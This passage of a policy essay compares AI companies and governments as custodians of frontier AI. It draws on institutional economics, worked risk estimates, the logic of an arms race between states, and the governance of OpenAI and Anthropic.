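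Komesar also observed that institutions tend to fail together. The early release cost each person in the world an expected $12.50, too little to justify negotiating with the company, hiring a lawyer or studying a candidate's AI policy. So when a market fails badly, politics may fail too. But politics may fail less badly, because voting takes much less effort than bargaining and a majority can protect everyone without each person's agreement.

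### Does Zhang compare the alternatives?

Zhang (2025), in *Nirvana AI Governance*, finds all three of Demsetz's fallacies in AI policy. Some people call for human oversight because AI makes mistakes, without checking whether humans make more. Others recommend licences and audits because companies pursue profit, without explaining why officials would do better. Zhang finds the free lunch fallacy in China's 2023 rules on generative AI, which forbid so much that chatbots may refuse reasonable requests. Zhang finds the third, the "people could be different" fallacy, in proposals for a legal duty on chatbots to tell the truth, since people are often careless with the truth themselves.

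Zhang does compare people with machines, pointing out that human decisions are also biased and hard to explain, so it is unreasonable to demand a full explanation only from AI. The essay's treatment of companies and governments is much more one-sided. Zhang lists officials' lack of expertise, poor information and slow reactions, but says that companies under enough market pressure will keep making their systems safer voluntarily.

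That is plausible for problems that customers notice, and Zhang says that self-regulation works especially well when users can see the improvement. But users can't see when a catastrophe becomes less likely, and most victims of a worldwide catastrophe would not be customers. The essay doesn't discuss harm to outsiders, races between companies or damages that no company could pay. On catastrophic risk, it therefore commits the grass-is-greener fallacy in the companies' favour.

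Zhang also recommends comparing AI with the real world, where people live well despite many risks. That comparison is sensible for bias and misinformation, which existed long before AI, but less so for a catastrophe that might leave nobody to adapt to it. Zhang concludes that policymakers should rigorously compare each proposal with the status quo. This is good advice, and it doesn't rule out licensing or any other specific proposal.

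### When a contract cannot describe safety

In *The Proper Scope of Government*, Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) offer a more formal way to decide whether a government should run a service itself or pay a company to do so. The choice matters only because no contract can cover everything, and the owner decides whatever the contract leaves out. The economists note that any regulation can be treated as an incomplete contract, so their model also applies to a regulated AI company.

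In the model, a manager can put effort *e* into cutting costs and effort *i* into improving quality. Cutting costs saves *c*(*e*) but does *b*(*e*) of damage to quality, while improvements are worth *β*(*i*) after paying for them. Society wants to maximise

*c*(*e*) − *b*(*e*) + *β*(*i*) − *e* − *i*

A private owner can cut costs without permission, and so keeps the whole saving and ignores the damage. To be paid for an improvement, the owner has to negotiate with the government, and the model assumes that they split the gain equally. The owner therefore maximises

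*c*(*e*) + ½*β*(*i*) − *e* − *i*

A public manager needs the government's approval for both kinds of change and maximises

½*λ*[*c*(*e*) − *b*(*e*) + *β*(*i*)] − *e* − *i*

Here *λ* is the share of the gain that the government could not get without that manager. It is 1 if the manager is irreplaceable and lower if someone else could carry out the manager's ideas.

A private owner cuts costs too much and improves quality too little, while a public manager does too little of both. Public ownership is better if the damage from cutting costs is nearly as large as the savings, and either quality improvements are unimportant or public managers have almost as much reason as private owners to make them. Private ownership is better if cutting costs does little damage.

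For example, suppose an AI laboratory's manager could save $100 million by shortening safety tests in ways the rules allow, which would take effort valued at $40 million. The manager could also invent a better test worth $30 million, with effort valued at $10 million. A private owner would do both. A public manager with a *λ* of 0.6 would do neither, because 30% of the gains would be $30 million and $9 million, less than the value of the effort in each case.

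If the shorter tests did $10 million of damage, society would gain $70 million from private ownership and nothing from public ownership. If they did $90 million of damage, private ownership would leave society $10 million worse off, so public ownership would be better. The two would be equally good at $80 million of damage. If the public manager were irreplaceable, they would invent the better test, and the break-even point would fall to $60 million.

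How this applies to AI depends on how much of safety a rule can describe. A rule can easily require a company to test whether a model helps people make a known pathogen. It is much harder to specify how thoroughly testers should search for dangers nobody has thought of, or what they should do about a strange result the week before a launch. Hart and colleagues found similar gaps in American prison accreditation. Its 463 standards typically required a prison to have written policies but didn't specify what the policies should say. A law that requires AI companies to publish safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards for each dangerous capability, can leave the same gap.

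The model also assumes that cutting costs never does more damage than it saves, which is probably wrong for catastrophic risk. In the earlier example, a company that skipped a testing programme would save $5 billion but cost society $50 billion in expected losses. A government that knew could pay the company to do the tests, but companies would then have a reason to threaten more such cuts. If the government didn't know, the public would bear the whole loss. Either way, the case for public control is stronger than in the original model.

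AI safety still needs many new methods, which is a reason to favour private companies. Hart and colleagues favour them for designing weapons, where innovation matters and buyers can test the results, but not for running the armed forces. By analogy, companies might do AI research while the state decides what they may release. The division is less clear for AI, because a model can be dangerous inside the laboratory before anyone considers releasing it.

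Distrust of politicians doesn't automatically favour companies either. In the model, a corrupt politician privatises too much, because a company will pay a larger bribe for a valuable contract than a manager will pay for an insecure public job, while a politician who wants to reward supporters with public jobs privatises too little. A government that is bad at running a laboratory may also be bad at supervising one. For instance, when a company running an immigration detention centre in New Jersey broke its contract, the federal agency in charge did too little to enforce it.

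### Disorder and dictatorship

In *The new comparative economics*, Djankov, Glaeser and colleagues (2003) focus more on the danger that a state will abuse its power. They use "disorder" to mean harm from other private parties, such as theft, accidents and monopoly prices, and "dictatorship" to mean harm from the state and its officials, including regulators who help companies keep out competitors.

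A society can control business through market pressure, lawsuits, regulation or state ownership. Each gives the state more power than the one before, which reduces disorder but increases dictatorship. The best choice is the one with the smallest total harm from both, so a society should move towards state control only as long as each step reduces disorder more than it increases dictatorship.

A fair comparison should use well-designed versions of both arrangements. Price controls, for example, can worsen both market failure and government failure, since officials can set prices to favour their friends while customers queue and pay bribes. Using badly designed price controls to represent all regulation would make markets look better than they are.

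The best arrangement also varies between countries and industries. Djankov and colleagues think regulation is most useful when one side is much weaker than the other, and less dangerous where government is open and the press is free. Their example is the United States after the Civil War, when railways and other large companies became too powerful for the courts to control. The victims of an AI catastrophe would also be in a weak position, which favours regulation. But a state that could replace soldiers and officials with AI would depend less on people who might refuse its orders, so a state-owned AI laboratory could be much more dangerous than a state-owned railway.

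AI also fits the two categories imperfectly. A state laboratory could have an accident, and a company with far better AI than anyone else could seize power. A fair comparison needs an estimate of both risks for each custodian.

### A worked comparison

Suppose that over the next decade companies would have a 2% risk of a catastrophic accident and a 0.5% risk of a catastrophic abuse of power. A government would be more careful about accidents, with a 1% risk, but its risk of abuse would be 2%. Suppose also that both would provide the benefits of AI equally quickly. These numbers are invented.

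The companies' total risk is about 2.5% and the government's is about 3%, so the companies are the better custodian, although they are twice as likely to have an accident. If independent courts and inspectors reduced the government's risk of abuse to 1%, its total would fall to 2% and it would become the better choice. The ranking changes when the government's risk of abuse falls below 1.5%, so people who agree about everything else can reach opposite conclusions if one of them trusts the government slightly more.

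The totals treat an accident and an abuse of power as equally bad. Some people would think a permanent dictatorship less bad than extinction, while others might think it worse. The table gives each custodian's total with abuse counted as half as bad as an accident, equally bad, and three times as bad. Each total is expressed as the equivalent risk of an accident.

| Abuse compared with an accident | Companies | Government with a 2% risk of abuse | Government with a 1% risk of abuse |
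|---|---|---|---|
| Half as bad | 2.25% | 2% | 1.5% |
| Equally bad | 2.5% | 3% | 2% |
| Three times as bad | 3.5% | 7% | 4% |

If abuse is half as bad, the government is the better custodian even with the higher risk of abuse. If abuse is three times as bad, companies are better even when the government's risk of abuse is only 1%.

Governments also change. Suppose there is a 75% chance of a government with a 0.5% risk of abuse and a 25% chance of one with a 5% risk. The average risk is about 1.6%, just above the point where the ranking changes, so companies would be slightly better custodians even though most governments would be safer than companies.

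Intermediate arrangements may be better than either. If a regulator reduced the companies' accident risk to 1.3% and raised the total risk of abuse only to 0.6%, the combined risk would be 1.9%, which is lower than the risk under unregulated companies or either version of the government.

### Is the better custodian attainable?

Williamson (2018) adds a test called remediableness. Under this test, we presume that an existing arrangement is efficient unless someone can describe a feasible alternative and put it into practice with an expected net gain, after counting any losses from the change itself. In the example, a government with a total risk of 2% is better than companies with 2.5%. But if moving the laboratories into public hands added 0.7 percentage points, perhaps because experienced safety staff left, the change would not be worth making.

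Williamson allows an exception where the obstacles to a better arrangement are unfair. If a safety law were impractical only because AI companies had paid politicians to block it, the companies could not cite its impracticality as proof that the present arrangement is efficient. But people will often disagree about which obstacles are unfair. Dagdeviren and Robertson, in *A Critical Assessment of Transaction Cost Theory and Governance of Public Services*, object that Williamson's approach to public and private governance could be used to support any arrangement.

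The presumption in favour of existing arrangements also seems weak for frontier AI. An institution that has lasted for a century has at least survived many problems. Companies have controlled frontier AI for only a few years, and they gained it by building the models first, without anyone comparing them with other custodians.

Williamson explains why a company that buys another can't be relied on to interfere only when it would help. Nothing enforces the new owner's promise to do so, and the owner controls the accounts and can misrepresent the circumstances. The managers, who no longer own the business, may take less care of it. A government might buy an AI company and plan to step in only for safety, hoping to avoid choosing between the two custodians, but it would face the same temptations, and elections could make them stronger.

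### When mistakes are permanent

Djankov and colleagues conclude that the best institution depends on facts about each country and industry that only evidence can establish. In most industries, a government can therefore try one arrangement, see how it works and change it if necessary. For example, a government that deregulates airlines and dislikes the result can regulate them again.

This doesn't work for a catastrophe that nobody can reverse, and a lack of catastrophes reveals very little. Suppose the risk of catastrophe were 2.5% per decade under companies and 3% under a government. The chance of getting through 300 years without one would be 47% under the companies and 40% under the government, so even three safe centuries would be only weak evidence about which was better.

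Most of the evidence has to come from near misses, tests, minor abuses of power and the record of other hazardous industries. This evidence is imperfect because a custodian might be good at preventing small accidents and still miss the danger of a large one.

An arrangement that a country can undo is also worth some sacrifice. Suppose the government's accident risk is again 1%, but its risk of abuse over the decade is equally likely to be 0.2% or 2.2%. Its average total risk is 2.2%, lower than the companies' 2.5%. Now suppose the country could learn within a year, by watching for minor abuses, which risk of abuse was the true one. If it could then return control to the companies, the average risk over the decade would fall to about 1.9%. If the transfer were permanent, the country would do better to leave companies in charge for that year while it studied the government, which would also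 give an average risk of about 1.9%.

Leaving companies in charge is not always reversible, though. A company could become too powerful to regulate, just as a government with the best AI could become too powerful to vote out, and nobody could undo a loss of control under either. Waiting is useful only if the people waiting can still change their minds and are learning something in the meantime.

The power to act on suspicion is also more valuable when harm is irreversible. Hart and colleagues give the example of nuclear weapons. A government can dismiss a general whom it suspects of treason, but if a private company held the weapons, the government might have to wait for a clear breach of contract, which could be too late. A law could give a regulator a similar power to suspend an AI company's work before anyone had proved a violation. If the government ran the laboratory, a court or legislature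 would need that power and the means to make the government obey.

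## Does rivalry between states put governments in the same race?

States can impose externalities on one another just as companies do. Each rival government expects to gain by leading in AI, while a catastrophe would harm people everywhere. A country's courts may be able to stop its own government from taking a reckless risk, but no authority above the rival governments can stop them, tax the risk, or punish whoever takes it.

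In the earlier example, releasing a model early earned a company $20 billion but added a 0.1% chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe. Suppose the US government makes the decision, and cares equally about every American but not at all about foreigners. If Americans would suffer a quarter of the loss, roughly their share of the world economy, the government counts an expected loss of $25 billion, rather than the $1 billion the company counted, and blocks the release.

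If the early release would also give the United States an advantage over China that the government values at $10 billion, the total gain rises to $30 billion and the government approves the release. The advantage is worth nothing to the world as a whole if China loses as much as the United States gains. Foreigners still bear the other $75 billion of the expected loss. The officials who approve the release are serving their citizens perfectly, without being lazy, corrupt or worried about an election.

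A risk of extinction would weigh more heavily on governments than on companies, because a company can't lose more than its assets, while a government's potential loss grows with the number of citizens who could die. If each life is valued at $10 million, a 0.1% risk of extinction is an expected loss of $3.4 trillion for 340 million Americans, about a tenth of the country's annual output. That would easily outweigh a $10 billion advantage, but perhaps not the value of winning to a country that expected the winner to dominate the world.

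### The security dilemma

Political scientists call it a "security dilemma" when a state arms to protect itself, its neighbours feel threatened and arm in reply, and all of them end up less safe although none wanted a conflict. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attackers have the advantage and nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

AI's civilian and military uses are very difficult to distinguish because they are often functionally identical, as Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). A data centre that trains a medical model could also train one for cyberattacks, so inspectors would have to examine a country's economic secrets as well as its military ones.

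Experts disagree about whether AI favours attackers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes fears that AI could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, leaving a country unable to retaliate after a nuclear attack. James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks that decoys and alternative delivery systems would defeat such an attack, which nobody could realistically test beforehand. But a government might still strike first if it wrongly believed its rival was about to gain the ability to disarm it.

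Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection that the most dangerous time is the long, uncertain period before AGI, when governments can't tell what their rivals have. She suggests that a faster and more transparent race might therefore be safer. But governments in a race have strong reasons to keep their progress secret, so the race may become faster without becoming more transparent.

### How states differ from companies

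The race models described earlier broadly apply to states, and some were developed with states in mind. But a state may fear foreign domination if it loses, where a company would risk bankruptcy. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning that officials might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind.

The small number of leading states should make restraint easier. Two governments can negotiate more easily than ten companies, and each can order all the companies in its territory to comply. Governments can also sign a treaty without worrying about antitrust law. They expect to deal with each other for decades, so each can reward the other's restraint or retaliate against cheating. However, a state can keep racing at a loss for much longer than a company, and a new president can abandon a predecessor's treaty.

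A company has to sell its models, which lets rivals test them, but a military laboratory can keep its models to itself. States are very good at stealing secrets, however. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, conclude that AI companies can't currently stop a determined state from stealing their models. Theft makes a long lead harder to keep, but it can also give a careless country the discoveries of a careful one.

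### When have rival states held back?

The worst precedent is the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, which provided for no routine inspections. After signing it, the Soviet government secretly expanded its weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Other governments were suspicious but had little proof until Soviet scientists began to defect in 1989. The United States had given up its own programme in 1969, but this did not stop the Soviet expansion. Some of the Soviet scientists later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

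The 1963 test ban worked better because it required less. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect the others' explosions from a distance. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections. The treaty greatly reduced the radioactive fallout that had been harming the three countries' own citizens, but the superpowers continued to develop weapons through underground tests. France and China didn't sign, and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

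The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limited the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, went much further, and every country eventually joined. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the cuts would cost Americans $21 billion and bring them benefits of about $1.4 trillion even if no other country took part. Members restricted trade with countries that had not joined, and rich members later paid poorer ones to switch to other chemicals. A few companies made most of the harmful chemicals and could hope to sell the substitutes.

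Restraint was possible when each state gained from its own good behaviour, could see whether others were cheating, or had something to offer or withhold. Fear of a shared danger was not enough, since the Soviet Union developed biological weapons even though germs released in a war could have spread back to its own territory.

A limit on the largest AI training runs would be most like the test ban. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the data centres needed for frontier models are relatively easy to monitor, though better algorithms may eventually let developers build dangerous systems without them. A ban on particular lines of research would be more like the biological weapons convention, because a small team could break it in secret. The success of the Montreal Protocol is the hardest to copy, because nobody has a substitute for the most capable AI that would give a state the same military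 power without the danger.

Rival states can also help each other to be safe without a treaty. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues want governments to share ways of keeping AI under control for the same reason: no state gains when its rival loses control. But a government might hesitate if the methods also made its rival's AI more useful.

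### What have governments done about AI?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that a racing state's priorities are to avoid slowing its own developers and to slow its rivals'. America's AI action plan of July 2025 fits the first fairly well. Its title began with "Winning the Race", and the plan called for removing regulations that held companies back. But it also directed officials to evaluate frontier models for national security risks and to support research on controlling AI, so speed was not its only goal.

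The US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 shows the second priority. Chinese companies had been able to use advanced American chips remotely, through data centres in other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule also adds licence requirements for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned customers. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), says the aim is to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around existing restrictions.

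But American policy has not been consistent. Rendall and colleagues note that the government has allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under some conditions. Supporters argue that these sales keep China dependent on American technology, but the sales also help a rival that the United States says it must beat.

China restricts AI exports too. In August 2020 it added technologies such as personalised recommendation algorithms to its catalogue of restricted exports, which gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok's American business. Like the United States, it treats some AI as a strategic asset. But it has allowed Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba to release many of their models for anyone to download, so it is probably not trying to hide everything from its rivals.

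Whether China is racing towards superintelligence is disputed. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign of it, and quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that people associated with the United States created almost all of the story that China is racing. However, Xi Jinping has called AI a strategic technology and told officials to master advanced chips. China could be competing for industrial leadership without trying to build superintelligence first. The Soviet weapons programme is a reason not to rely too much on public evidence, but a government that assumes its rival is racing may start a race by responding.

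Britain has taken a different approach. On 30 November 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which he hopes to agree during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
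- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The announcement sets no limit on the speed of development and no penalty for breaking the agreement. Reporting and independent checks could still help build the trust a stricter treaty would need. Britain also has less to lose from restraint than the two leading countries. Google DeepMind is based in London, but it belongs to an American company.

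A penalty modelled on the Montreal Protocol may be feasible. Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel", in which leading states and companies would set standards for distinguishing military from civilian AI and keep outsiders out of valuable markets. Export controls on chips could enforce an agreement similarly, if governments offered access to chips in return for inspections instead of using the controls only to stay ahead.

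### Does rivalry drive deregulation?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that governments have come to see safety rules as a handicap in a contest between nations. Senator Ted Cruz, for example, said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to burden developers with European-style rules. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, finds a weaker form of the same pattern in China, which dropped a general licensing requirement from its 2023 draft rules on generative AI but kept security assessments and censorship. He also blames rivalry for weak international agreements such as the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, in which governments' only binding commitment was to meet again.

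This evidence shows that politicians use rivalry as an argument, but not how much it changes their decisions. Companies had many other reasons to oppose regulation, and a senator who already disliked it might have voted the same way without China. Abiri thinks the argument persists partly because it suits technology companies.

He gives three reasons against giving up safety rules for speed. First, a lead doesn't last. On one popular ranking of chatbots, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Those figures are now old, and they measure which answers users prefer, not military power. And even a lead of a few months could be decisive if AI began to improve itself very quickly.

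Second, Abiri argues that good regulation doesn't have to slow companies much. The US Food and Drug Administration's median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after reforms that included user fees. This shows that a well-funded regulator can be faster than a poorly funded one, but it doesn't show that approval is faster than having no regulator. A rule that prevents catastrophes must sometimes stop a release, however efficient the regulator is.

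His third reason is the most persuasive. If a country races to build a dangerous capability and its rivals copy it within months, the country soon loses its advantage but still faces the danger.

### Is falling behind more dangerous?

In 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made an influential case for racing. If the United States were well ahead, he argued, it could slow down at the most dangerous moment and use the extra time to work on safety. It could then negotiate international rules from a position of strength. If China won, an authoritarian government might use superintelligence to make its rule permanent.

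A large lead would reduce the pressure to cut corners. But Rendall and colleagues point out that the plan depends on China not attacking before the United States wins, and on American leaders choosing to spend their lead on safety. They add that an American monopoly could also help a dictator at home. The attempt to get ahead may also fail if China speeds up in response and the gap stays the same.

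Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum go further and argue that racing is against a state's own interest. They start with a prisoner's dilemma and revise its payoffs in three steps, shown in the table. Higher scores are better for the state making the choice.

| Step in the argument | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
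| A race is more dangerous than its supporters admit | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| The winner may not be able to dominate the loser | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation brings further benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first revision leaves the prisoner's dilemma in place, since 4 is still more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. By the last row, the later revisions have turned it into a coordination game, like the companies' race when the risk was 30%. If the scores were exact, a state would hold back whenever it thought there was more than a one in three chance that its rival would too. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend only the ranking to be taken seriously.

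The last step assumes some of what it needs to prove, because states get the benefits of cooperation only if they manage to cooperate. But the table may also understate the danger of racing, because it adds danger only when both states race, and a state racing alone could also lose control of AI.

Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) also concludes that the two states would both prefer to hold back if they trusted each other. It adds that no realistic agreement could change the payoffs when a state thinks its survival is at stake. In that case, a treaty could not force an unwilling state to stop, but inspections could still reassure a willing one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more hopeful that severe penalties, such as economic sanctions, would deter cheating.

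*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert, Dung and colleagues, 2026) finds that self-interest can lead to restraint only in some conditions. In the paper's model, racing brings a 15% risk of catastrophe. Both states pause if their leaders think a catastrophe would be bad enough compared with the prize, and both race if their leaders think it would be much less bad. In between, the result may depend on trust, or the leading state may pause while the other tries to overtake it.

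The two states are most tempted to race when they are nearly level. The narrowing gap that Abiri describes could therefore either weaken or strengthen that temptation, because it makes a lasting victory less likely but gives each side more hope of getting ahead. Roussel and colleagues think leaders increasingly fear losing control, but much of their evidence comes from scientists' open letters and opinion polls. Burnham's warning is more direct evidence about governments, though not about the two that matter most.

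### How much of this is government failure?

One way to separate the two failures is to ask what a government would do if it served its citizens perfectly but still had a foreign rival. In the first example, it would ignore the $75 billion of expected loss that falls on foreigners. Bad incentives at home could make a government ignore at most the other $25 billion. So at least three-quarters of the neglected loss is market failure among states, and the share would be about 96% if the harm fell evenly on the world's population.

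The smaller part can still change the outcome. Without the $10 billion advantage over China, a government that counted the $25 billion would have stopped the release, while one that cared only about the next election might not have. Rivalry doesn't excuse a government for neglecting precautions that barely slow development, such as requiring companies to report serious incidents. Protecting models from theft would even help a country stay ahead. If a government doesn't take these precautions, its own politics are a more likely explanation than rivalry. The Soviet weapons programme probably involved both failures, because mistrust of the Americans gave officials a reason to cheat and secrecy prevented Soviet citizens from objecting.

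The two failures can also make each other worse. Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying about a Chinese threat comes from technology companies, which gain if the government treats regulation as a danger to national security. If those companies exaggerate the threat and China then responds to the American build-up, their rent-seeking will have helped create a real race.

Moving control of AI from companies to national governments would therefore solve only part of the problem. It could end the race between companies within each country, and governments would have reason to consider more of the harm than companies do. But the two governments would still be racing each other unless they could agree to stop.

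## How far do mission, reputation and staff restrain a company?

The companies in the earlier examples care only about their own gains and losses, but real AI companies may care about more. OpenAI began as a nonprofit that promised to benefit humanity, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they were worried about safety. Even a company that cares about nobody else may be careful if recklessness would drive away customers, employees or investors, or provoke regulators.

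### How much would a company have to care?

The early release earns the company $20 billion, against an expected loss of $1 billion for itself and $99 billion for everyone else. Let *w* now be the weight that the company, instead of a regulator, gives to other people's losses. In billions of dollars, releasing and waiting are equally attractive when

20 = 1 + 99*w*

so the company waits if *w* is above about 0.19, the same threshold as for the partly captured regulator. It has to be willing to give up $1 to spare strangers about $5 of expected harm.

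Now suppose a rival would release a similar model anyway, so that waiting averts only a tenth of the harm. The equation becomes

20 = 0.1 × (1 + 99*w*)

and *w* has to be about 2. The company would have to care about strangers twice as much as about itself. A wholly public-spirited company, with a *w* of 1, would avert $10 billion of expected harm by giving up $20 billion, so it releases the model.

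| Share of the harm that waiting averts | Weight needed before the company waits |
|---|---|
| All | 0.19 |
| Half | 0.39 |
| A fifth | 1.0 |
| A tenth | 2.0 |

If the $20 billion is new value, releasing is also the right choice for society once the rival is certain to release. If the company only takes the money from its rival, society gains nothing and bears another $10 billion of expected loss, but only a company that also cared about its rival's shareholders would wait. Two public-spirited companies may therefore both release because each expects the other to, although the world would be better off if both waited.

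The Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, expect little benefit from restraint at one or two companies, because other companies will take the opportunities they give up. Anthropic, which in February 2026 dropped its pledge to pause unilaterally, seems to reason similarly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's stock-market filing that it will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

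A company with no concern for outsiders will still wait if the release would cost it more than $19 billion in lost customers, staff or official goodwill. If the loss were only $10 billion, the weight it must place on outsiders' interests before it would wait falls from 0.19 to 0.09.

### Can a mission bind a company?

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. In Delaware, where both companies are incorporated, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors for getting the balance wrong, which leaves out the victims of a careless release. This legal form therefore protects directors who want to be careful but puts little pressure on others to be careful.

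Both companies also gave some people the power to put the mission before investors' wishes. Fried and Reiter call such people "mission guardians" and know of only one earlier case of such sharp conflict between guardians and investors, at the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that would protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the board announced that it would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, harming investors, and in 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company permanent rights to sell the ice cream, the opposite of what the board wanted.

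On 17 November 2023, the directors of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with them, Fortune (2023) reported. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, apparently had no warning. By the following Monday, 747 of the 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The letter complained that the board had not explained itself. It also said the board had told executives that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission, The Decoder (2023) reported. Altman returned within five days, and all but one of the original directors left.

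OpenAI's directors had the legal power to sacrifice the investors' money and were apparently willing to use it. They lost because most of the company's value lay in its staff, who could leave, and Microsoft was ready to hire them. This is strong evidence that formal control is not enough, but weaker evidence that a board protecting a company's mission is bound to fail, because a board that had explained its reasons and won over senior staff beforehand might have succeeded.

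Fried and Reiter conclude that dismissing Altman worked against the board's mission, since safety-minded directors and researchers left and Altman returned. Some of the researchers started companies that could compete with OpenAI, which could make matters worse if the earlier race models are right. But nobody knows how careful OpenAI would have been if the board had not acted.

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all the company's directors, and its safety committee can veto decisions on safety. Fried doubts that this changes much. He said in an interview for *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) that Altman chose the current board, and nearly all the Foundation's directors also sit on it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware may be a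 better check, because they can enforce the Foundation's duty to focus on safety. But Fried suspects that OpenAI will ask them to relax the terms if its structure makes it hard to sell shares at a good price.

### Who can overrule Anthropic's trustees?

Anthropic's guardians are the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, who have no financial stake in the company and choose a majority of its directors. Fried and Reiter describe a "kill switch" that let a large enough majority of investors remove the trustees. They think it protected investors, because trustees who fear dismissal won't go too far against investors' interests. It also made the trustees less useful to everyone else. The blog AI Lab Watch complained that Anthropic had never shown the Trust could do anything shareholders disliked.

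Even an empty seat could weaken the Trust. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the Trust had filled only three of its four seats on the seven-seat board in October 2026, and the chief executive could break a tie. The three directors chosen by the Trust could therefore have lost a vote to the other three.

Anthropic went public in November 2026 with a different balance of power. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share that gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trustees also have no authority over strategy or daily management. For now, Anthropic's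 restraint depends mainly on how much the seven co-founders care about people outside the company, and on whether they still care when waiting costs the company money.

Public shareholders can't force the founders to hurry, and they don't seem to have demanded much in return for accepting this. Before the sale, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for a company with a public mission. Anthropic still expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a concurrent private sale, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). Investors may trust the founders' judgement, or they may expect the mission to cost them little.

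The founders' votes don't free them from the company's bills, either. Anthropic has committed to $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure, according to *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026). A long pause would leave it paying for computers that earned much less than planned.

### Staff who leave or speak out

Leading AI researchers are hard to replace, so employees can restrain a company by threatening to leave. OpenAI's employees showed the power of this threat in their 2023 letter, but they used it to bring back Sam Altman, the chief executive whom the board had removed. Many of them also owned shares, and OpenAI was about to let them sell some at a valuation of about $86 billion. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that employees with shares will care more about profit than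 about the mission. OpenAI's employees may also have trusted Altman or disliked the board's silence, but their loyalty and their financial interests both favored his return.

Employees can lose money by speaking out against their company. OpenAI threatened to take back shares that departing employees had already earned unless they signed an exit agreement promising not to criticise it. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign in 2024, although he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. The company dropped the threat that May, after journalists published the terms.

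In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published a letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to:

- stop using contracts to prevent criticism about risks
- let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts
- support a culture of open criticism
- refrain from punishing people who go public after other channels have failed.

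"A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", a 2024 open letter from current and former employees of AI companies, argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly cover illegal acts, whereas many AI risks come from conduct that is still legal. California's SB 53 later enacted part of what the letter requested by protecting some employees who report catastrophic risks.

The first letter got 747 signatures and the second got 13, partly because people had more to lose by signing the second. Almost everyone at OpenAI had signed the first, so signing it was fairly safe, and success would protect the value of their shares. The people who signed the second risked their careers and could expect no financial gain.

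Former employees intervened again in April 2025, when 12 of them filed a court brief opposing OpenAI's plan to end the nonprofit's control. In May, the company announced that the nonprofit would keep control. The brief may have helped, but OpenAI had also been negotiating with the two attorneys general, who had the legal power to obstruct the plan.

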